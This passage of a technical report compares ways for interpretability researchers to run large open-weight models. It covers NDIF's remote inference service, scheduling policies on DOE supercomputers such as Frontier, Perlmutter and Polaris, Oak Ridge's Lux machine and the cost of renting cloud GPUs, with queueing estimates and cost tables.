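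Running the operations where the model is loaded saves a lot of data transfer. The 4 GB of activations that Llama 3.1 405B produces for a 1,000-token prompt would take more than a minute to download at 60 MB per second, the network speed in one of the tests. If the researcher only wants to know how much a change affected one next-token score, the server can calculate that and return a single number.

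The library also supports gradients and can combine many forward passes into a single request. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give code for training a linear probe on NDIF this way. Before sending anything, the library can check the shapes of the data on the researcher's computer, which catches one of the common hook mistakes from section 6 without using a GPU.

### Where NDIF runs and what it offers

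NDIF is based at Northeastern University in Boston, but its models run on a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. NDIF's *The Fabric* identifies the machine as Delta and lists nodes with Nvidia H200 and A40 GPUs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* instead name DeltaAI, a related NCSA machine, so NDIF may have moved between the two or use both.

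NDIF's *NNsight* lists Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models of various sizes and refers users to a status page for the current selection. DeepSeek-R1 can mean a model with 671 billion parameters or one of several much smaller ones, so the list does not show how large a model researchers can count on. Access is free for research and teaching, but users need a US affiliation or a collaborator with one. People who don't write code can run some experiments from a web page.

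Part of the motivation was a survey of 184 interpretability papers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that the median open-weight model released in 2024 was 10.3 times the size of the median model studied in that year's papers, up from 2.7 times in 2019–2020. They suggest that the difficulty of running large models is one reason for the gap. The survey can't establish this, since researchers may also choose small models for being easier to understand.

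### NDIF's speed and its limits

The main speed test used activation patching on 32 short prompts. The researchers timed it on their own node with four H100s, where they had to load the model first, and on NDIF, where the model was already loaded.

| Model | Own node: loading | Own node: each run | NDIF: set-up | NDIF: each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | 1.9 seconds | 0.12 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
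| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 seconds | 0.33 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 1.0 second |
| OPT, 66 billion parameters | 23.7 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

NDIF was slower on every individual run, by between about 0.4 and 0.9 seconds, and all of its advantage came from not having to load the model. With Llama 3.1 70B, the node's owner would catch up after about 114 runs:

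(43.6 − 0.7) ÷ (2.37 − 1.99) ≈ 114

At 32 experiments a day, that is more than three days of exploration. This comparison leaves out the queue wait for the private node, which could easily be longer than everything else in the table. A planned sweep with thousands of separate runs would go faster on the researcher's own nodes, although combining passes into one request should reduce NDIF's overhead.

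The loading times are also a useful check on section 5, which had no measurements for large models. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 GB at 16 bits, so the node loaded it at roughly 3.2 GB per second. This is between the two speeds assumed for Frontier in section 5, although the node's hardware is different from Frontier's.

NDIF has one copy of each model, and the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested ran one request at a time. They simulated up to 100 people requesting the activations of one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of people. They planned to process several people's requests in one forward pass, which should shorten response times.

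How many researchers can share one copy depends mostly on how long their experiments take. The share of time the model is busy is

number of researchers × run time ÷ time between one person's experiments

If each person runs a five-minute experiment every 15 minutes, three people keep the model fully occupied. If each run takes 2.4 seconds instead, as in the patching test, about 190 people would keep it busy half the time. But one 40-minute job, such as the slowest attribution graph in section 2, would hold up everyone else unless the service limited the length of requests or ran long ones on a separate copy.

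NDIF doesn't seem to have published how long real users wait or how often its models are unavailable. *vLLM-Lens* also reports that intervention graphs were hard to debug. Researchers depend on NDIF's choice of models, so someone who wants to study a model released last week may still have to load it on their own nodes.

### Running users' code safely

A DOE laboratory that wanted to host something like NDIF would have to decide how to run users' code safely. The centres already run users' code, but each job runs under its owner's account on nodes that no one else is using. On a shared server, many people's experiments run in the same process, so a malicious or careless one could read other people's results, damage the model or crash the server.

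Argonne avoids this by allowing only functions its administrators have registered in advance. A service could offer activations under the same rule, with one function that returns the residual stream and another that applies a steering vector, much as *vLLM-Lens* does. Users would send only numbers and settings. This is probably the easiest version for a security team to approve, but it would exclude experiments that nobody anticipated when writing the functions.

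Intervention graphs allow far more, because a user can combine any of the library's operations. NDIF gives users a copy of the model's parameters rather than the originals, and undoes every change when the request ends. It also requires the developer's permission for models with restricted access. These safeguards may not stop a valid request from filling the GPU's memory or running for hours, so a laboratory would still need limits on time and memory.

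A third option is to give each research group its own copy of the model, in a job under one member's account, so that code from one group can't affect another. This works like the pilot job, except that the laboratory would supply the tested server software and the connection from outside. It uses more nodes, but it requires little change to the centres' security rules and could be a sensible first step.

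### Holding nodes that are often idle

Keeping Kimi K3 loaded on 13 Frontier nodes all year would use about 114,000 node-hours, roughly four times the average discretionary award in 2024. But those nodes are only 0.14 per cent of the machine, and 114,000 node-hours is about 1 per cent of what went unused on Frontier that year. Oak Ridge already sets aside 64 Frontier nodes for notebooks and other on-demand work, so there is a precedent for reserving nodes this way.

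Nodes that kept a model loaded would probably be idle much of the time. Argonne's service generated about 3.8 billion tokens from single requests in its first ten months, an average of roughly 150 tokens per second. One Sophia node can generate about 1,700 per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. The comparison is rough, because the service runs models of many sizes, but it suggests that Argonne accepts a lot of idle capacity in return for quick replies. Interpretability has fewer users than text generation, so permanently loaded models might be harder to justify for interpretability alone.

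A laboratory could reduce the waste by serving researchers who run experiments and people who only want text from the same copy of a model. vLLM can process ordinary prompts and prompts with steering in the same batch, so the people who only want text could keep the GPUs busy between experiments. Argonne could try this on Sophia without involving Aurora. The five rotating nodes could hold Llama 3.1 405B, which needs about three of them at 16 bits. Mistral Large 4 would need seven nodes, and Kimi K3 would not fit even on all ten reserved nodes.

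### Who would maintain it

NDIF already publishes its server code under the MIT licence, according to its *National Deep Inference Fabric*, so a laboratory could install it without paying or asking permission. Keeping it working would take more effort, because open-weight models with new designs appear every few months, and each may need changes to both the serving software and the code that finds the model's layers. According to the comparison in *vLLM-Lens*, NNsight's version for vLLM worked with only one release of that program.

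Argonne's staff wrote most of FIRST and already maintain its gateway, logins and model list, so adding access to activations would be a modest addition to their work. ALCF invites users to ask about private model deployments, so an interpretability group could propose a trial that way. Oak Ridge has the login system and the vLLM servers, and Lux, which can run permanent services under Kubernetes, may suit such a service better than Frontier. Either laboratory could also copy NCSA's arrangement, in which the centre provides the nodes and the NDIF team provides the software and supports its users.

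For the largest models, someone would also have to adapt the software to the leadership machines' GPUs. NDIF's published system uses Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs. Tanikanti and colleagues list AMD's MI250, a close relative of Frontier's GPUs, among the hardware their service supports, but not Aurora's Intel GPUs. Argonne plans to add machines from Cerebras and Nvidia to the service. A researcher who wants to explore Kimi K3 on Aurora would therefore have to get hooks working on a model split across at least eight nodes, then set up a pilot job.

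## Other ways to share a large machine

A centre can start small jobs within minutes if it has idle nodes or can take nodes from running jobs. Either way, other users get less computing time. On a machine as large as Frontier, the loss could be under 1 per cent if the small jobs use only one or two nodes each.

### Why quick starts need spare nodes

In the simplest model of a queue, one machine runs one job at a time in order of arrival, and jobs arrive at random and vary in length. If the machine is busy for a share u of the time, then

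mean wait = mean job length × u ÷ (1 − u)

When a machine is busy half the time, the average job waits for one job length. The wait rises to nine job lengths when the machine is busy 90 per cent of the time, and to 19 at 95 per cent. At Frontier's 2024 utilisation of 86.7 per cent, the wait would be 6.5 job lengths.

Small jobs on a real supercomputer usually have much shorter waits than the formula gives. A one-node job can start as soon as any of thousands of nodes comes free, and backfill lets it go ahead of jobs that are waiting for more room. The formula fits a full-machine job better, because that job needs every node at once. But people submit jobs in bursts and mostly during working hours, which makes waits longer than the formula gives.

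The number of nodes matters most. The table applies the other assumptions to a pool of nodes that accepts only one-node sessions, averaging one hour each.

| Share of time busy | Average wait, 1 node | 8 nodes | 64 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | Under 1 minute | Almost none |
| 80% | 4 hours | 17 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 90% | 9 hours | 53 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 19 hours | 2.1 hours | 11 minutes |

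A large pool can therefore be busy most of the time and still start sessions quickly, while a small one needs a lot of idle time to do the same.

Perlmutter's size also helps explain why high priority works so well there. If jobs held their nodes for six hours on average and ended at evenly spread times, one of the 1,792 GPU nodes would come free every 12 seconds, so the person at the head of the queue would hardly wait. High priority works less well on Frontier, where one 9,000-node job can hold nearly the whole machine for 12 hours.

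### Setting nodes aside

If Oak Ridge reserved another 64 of Frontier's 9,408 nodes for short interactive sessions, the pool would take up 0.7 per cent of the machine, or about 561,000 node-hours a year. That is as much as 19 average discretionary projects together received in 2024. If the pool were busy 80 per cent of the time, most of its node-hours would still go to research, and about 112,000 would go unused, equal to 1 per cent of what Frontier left unused in 2024.

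Users with the largest jobs would be worse off because they could no longer use every node. A reserve that applied only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays would take less from them, about 0.2 per cent of the machine's yearly capacity, and full-machine jobs could run at night.

Oak Ridge has been more generous in the past. In 2008, NCCS reserved about 10 per cent of Jaguar for debugging from 10 a.m. to 7 p.m., Monday to Thursday, with a one-hour limit on jobs. Over a full week, those 36 hours came to about 2 per cent of the machine's capacity, three times the share that 64 Frontier nodes would take up if reserved all year.

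A reserve can also grow when other nodes are idle. According to ALCF's *Running Jobs on Polaris*, the debug queue has eight dedicated nodes and can use another 16 if production jobs don't need them. Eight nodes can mean long waits at busy times, so the extra 16 probably help a great deal.

A few copies of a large model can fill a reserve. Sixty-four Frontier nodes can hold only four copies of Kimi K3, at 13 nodes each. If people took turns in one-hour sessions and the four copies were in use 80 per cent of the time, the average wait would be about 45 minutes. For models of this size, a shared copy that stays loaded would be a much better use of the nodes.

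### Booking a time in advance

A reservation gives a researcher a start time they can rely on. ALCF asks for the request form at least five business days ahead. NERSC also accepts reservation requests from people whose work doesn't fit any of its job classes, according to its *Choosing a QOS for Your Job*.

Five days' notice can work even when each experiment depends on the last, because the researcher only has to know in advance when they want to work and can decide on the experiments once the session starts. Two Frontier nodes from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. for a working week would be enough to explore Llama 3.1 405B, and OLCF would charge 80 node-hours. A group could also ask for the same two afternoons every week.

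Other users lose a little time before each reservation begins, because the scheduler has to empty the nodes. When the reservation is for two nodes, short jobs can easily fill that time. Staff time is probably a bigger obstacle, since people have to read each request. A centre could handle a few standing reservations this way but not hundreds, unless it let users book small sessions automatically.

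### Stopping other people's jobs

With preemption, the nodes that a centre needs for urgent work don't have to be idle beforehand. They run jobs whose owners have agreed to interruptions, usually in return for a lower charge or a longer time limit. The details for Perlmutter's GPU nodes come from NERSC:

| Class | Largest job | Longest job | When the centre may stop it | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
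| Perlmutter, "preempt" | 128 nodes | 48 hours | After 2 hours | Normal for 2 hours, then a quarter |
| Perlmutter, "debug_preempt" | 2 nodes | 30 minutes | After 5 minutes | A quarter |
| Perlmutter, "overrun" | No maximum | 48 hours | After 2 hours | None, but only for projects that have run out of hours |
| Polaris, "preemptable" | 10 nodes | 72 hours | At any time | Not stated |

Preemption wastes far less time than an idle reserve. If a training run saves a checkpoint every ten minutes and needs five minutes to restart, an interruption wastes about ten minutes on average. If NERSC took a node away four times a day, the node would lose less than 3 per cent of its time.

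The guaranteed period limits how many nodes the centre can take at a given moment. A 48-hour job can be interrupted for 96 per cent of its run, but a three-hour job for only a third. A centre that depends on preemption therefore needs a steady supply of long interruptible jobs, and it cannot control how many people submit them.

Interpretability researchers can benefit from either side of this arrangement, since their exploratory sessions can take nodes from other users and their SAE training can run in the discounted class. But NERSC charges every "preempt" job for at least two hours, so a 30-minute experiment is charged four times as much there as in the regular class.

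The "debug_preempt" class is better for brief tests. Loading Gemma-2-9B and running a three-minute experiment takes about four minutes, which is within the guaranteed five minutes. A longer test might not finish, but each attempt is charged at a quarter of the normal rate.

Polaris has a harsher version, in which approved users can use the "demand" queue to get up to 56 nodes, a tenth of the machine, for an hour. To make room, the scheduler may kill jobs in the "preemptable" queue without warning, so their owners can't save their work at the last moment, though a setting in the job script makes PBS restart the job afterwards. Researchers who want a single node for an afternoon can't easily avoid the preemptable queue, because the production queue requires at least ten nodes and the debug queues limit jobs to one hour.

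The risk of interruption may be acceptable for a model server. Llama 3.1 405B would fit on six Polaris nodes with a tenth of the memory free, and its weights would still be on disk after an interruption. The researcher would lose whatever was in the server's memory and have to wait for nodes again.

### Paying or qualifying for a higher place

NERSC's "premium" class gives jobs a higher place in the queue at twice the normal charge, or four times once a project has used 20 per cent of its allocation on such jobs. The head of the project has to permit its use. Few exploratory projects would find the extra charge a problem. A two-hour session on one node uses four node-hours at the doubled rate, and a project with thousands of node-hours is likely to run out of working days first. The limit of five jobs at a time matters little to someone running one session.

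A premium job delays the jobs it overtakes. NERSC limits these delays by charging more for premium jobs, so that fewer people submit them. If every job were premium, the queue would have the same order as before.

The "realtime" class ranks higher still and has no surcharge, but NERSC has to approve each project and sets its limits individually. It is for jobs with a real-time component outside the computer, such as support for a running experiment at another facility. An instrument may keep producing data whether or not a node is free, and its operators may need the analysis before they can adjust it. Interpretability researchers have a weaker case for realtime access, because waiting loses them working time but they can run the same experiment the next day. The case might be stronger for a safety team that had to examine a model before a fixed release date.

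Giving small jobs very high priority is riskier on a leadership machine. Suppose the scheduler has almost finished collecting nodes for a job that needs all 9,408, and a one-hour session takes one of them. In the worst case, the other 9,407 nodes sit idle for an hour, although backfill would use some of that time. A separate pool of 64 nodes avoids this, because interactive sessions never take a node that a large job is waiting for.

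### Sharing nodes and limiting GPUs

If Frontier let users share nodes, a 64-node reserve could hold 512 single-GPU sessions instead of 64. Most of the models in section 2 fit on one GPU, so this would help more researchers than any change in priority.

Sharing nodes can lengthen the wait for users who need whole ones. Eight single-GPU sessions can share one node, but if they are spread over eight nodes, a job that needs a full node cannot use any of the eight. A centre can reduce the problem by packing sessions together and allowing sharing on only part of the machine. Users of a shared node may also slow each other down, particularly when one of them is loading a large file.

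Some university clusters have rules that suit small jobs better. Washington University in St. Louis sets no practical limit on the number of jobs but caps each user at 24 GPUs at once and each account at 32, according to WashU CHPC's *Guide for Slurm*. A user with 26 single-GPU probe-training jobs could run 24 of them at once, while Aurora's capacity queue would run two.

At the University of Kentucky, the maximum run time falls as a job requests more processor cores (*SLURM Queues*), the reverse of Frontier's rule. Large jobs therefore release their nodes sooner, while small jobs can run for days. On Frontier, such a rule would force big simulations to stop and restart more often, and each restart of a 9,000-node job wastes time on every node. Raising the limit only for small jobs would be easier to introduce, and Frontier's extended partition already does this to a modest degree.

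### Lux

Lux, Oak Ridge's new machine for AI work, opened to scientific users on 16 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) estimates that Lux has about 504 nodes with eight GPUs each, based on dividing the machine's peak speed by that of one GPU.

Each Lux node has eight GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, or 2,304 GB in total. Mistral Large 4, with a trillion parameters, takes up 2,000 GB at 16 bits, so it fits on one Lux node with 304 GB left over, while on Frontier it needs five nodes. Kimi K3 needs three Lux nodes instead of 13 Frontier nodes, and Llama 3.1 405B needs four Lux GPUs, or half a node. A researcher could therefore explore a trillion-parameter model from a notebook on one Lux node, without the software for spreading commands over several nodes.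 OLCF also gives Lux's speed for 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, so developers' compressed releases may run there without conversion.

Lux has two schedulers. Slurm runs batch jobs on one part of the machine, and Kubernetes runs programs on the other. OLCF adjusts the size of each part to demand. A Slurm job has an end time, but Kubernetes can keep a program running indefinitely:

1. The user packs the program and its libraries into a container, a bundle that runs the same way on any suitable node.
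2. In a short file called a deployment, the user states what should be running, for example one copy of a model server with eight GPUs.
3. Kubernetes starts the container on a node with enough free GPUs. The running copy is called a pod.
4. If the server crashes or the node fails, Kubernetes starts a replacement, on another node if necessary.
5. A fixed address, called a service, leads to whichever copy is running, so a notebook can reconnect without knowing which node the model is on.

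OLCF covers deployments, services and browser access in its Lux guide. Kubernetes can also run tasks that end, called "Jobs". William & Mary, a university in Virginia, explains that a Job retries after a failure, up to a limit, and can have a deadline.

A replacement server still has to reload the model. Loading 2,000 GB would take about ten minutes at the 3.2 GB per second that NDIF's developers achieved on their own node.

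Permanent services make the utilisation problem worse, because no time limit forces their owners to return the nodes. NVIDIA's *Agent Substrate* (2026) describes this problem for AI agents, which spend most of their time waiting for a person, a tool or a model. A session with its own pod holds memory even while idle. A researcher who reads for 12 minutes after every three-minute experiment similarly leaves a model idle. OLCF would need to limit how long a service can be idle, or encourage groups to share services.

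OLCF's public overview of Lux gives no maximum job length, and the queue limits are in the user guide. According to the overview, partners can use anything from one node to the full system, though permanent services may reduce the size of the largest job. The overview puts the yearly supply at 3.5 million node-hours, about 79 per cent of what 504 nodes could provide running continuously. The rest presumably covers maintenance and idle time. If OLCF does leave a fifth of the machine free, small jobs should start quickly.

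Few interpretability groups will be able to use Lux, however. Half the node-hours are for the Genesis Mission, whose projects on Lux cover fusion power plants, materials and manufacturing, and water forecasting, according to AMD. An interpretability group might get access by joining one of these projects, perhaps to study the models that the materials project trains.

AMD, which helped pay for the machine, gets the other half. It will use part of this for development and testing and offer part to paying partners. Partners must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, equivalent to running 40 nodes continuously. A group that needed only one node (4,380 node-hours) would therefore have to buy 40 times what it needed. Forty such groups could in principle buy a share together, or an organisation such as NDIF could buy the time and host models for them.

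Researchers across the US would get "cloud-like access" to Lux, according to a 2025 announcement carried by Business Wire. Kubernetes makes Lux resemble a cloud service, but cloud companies also rent single GPUs by the hour.

### Other public machines and rented GPUs

Public machines outside DOE do not necessarily start jobs faster. DeltaAI in Illinois and Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol in England both use Slurm, so there is also a queue for people who log in directly. Their Nvidia GPUs are an advantage, because researchers write most interpretability software for Nvidia hardware first. Measurements from Jean Zay in France may be a rough guide to waits on such machines. Only 37 per cent of the jobs counted on its H100 nodes started within 45 seconds.

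Renting from a cloud company avoids the queue as long as the company has GPUs available. The price has to cover the time when GPUs sit unrented, and this idle capacity makes quick starts possible. Prices differ between companies and change often, so the table assumes $3 per GPU-hour for illustration.

| | Usual start | Longest session | Cost to the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlmutter, interactive | Within 6 minutes, or NERSC cancels the request | 4 hours | Node-hours from an allocation |
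| Polaris, "demand" | Soon, because ALCF can stop other jobs | 1 hour | Node-hours from an allocation, and prior approval |
| NDIF's models at NCSA | About a second if the model is loaded and free | No session to expire | Free with a US affiliation or collaborator |
| Rented GPUs | Minutes, if available | Until the customer stops paying | $3 per GPU-hour |

At that price, most of the projects in section 2 would be cheap. Arora and colleagues used about 24 GPU-hours to trace 10,000 addition problems, which would cost $72, and a day of exploring Gemma-2-9B on one GPU would cost $24. An employer probably pays more than either amount for an afternoon that a researcher loses to a queue.

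Large models are a different matter. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory, and cloud companies commonly rent it in nodes of eight. With a tenth of the memory free, an eight-hour day would cost:

| Model | GPUs | Cost per day | Cost for 200 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | $192 | $38,400 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16 | $384 | $76,800 |
| Kimi K3 | 48 | $1,152 | $230,400 |

A university group might manage the first of these on a research grant, but the last costs more than many groups could spend. Renting 48 connected GPUs for a single day may also be hard, because companies often want a longer commitment for that many. Running Kimi K3 on Frontier would use 104 node-hours in an eight-hour day, or 20,800 over 200 days, less than the average discretionary award in 2024. A free allocation could therefore be worth a few hours of waiting each day for a group that studies the largest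 models, but a group that works on Gemma-2-9B would do better to rent a GPU.
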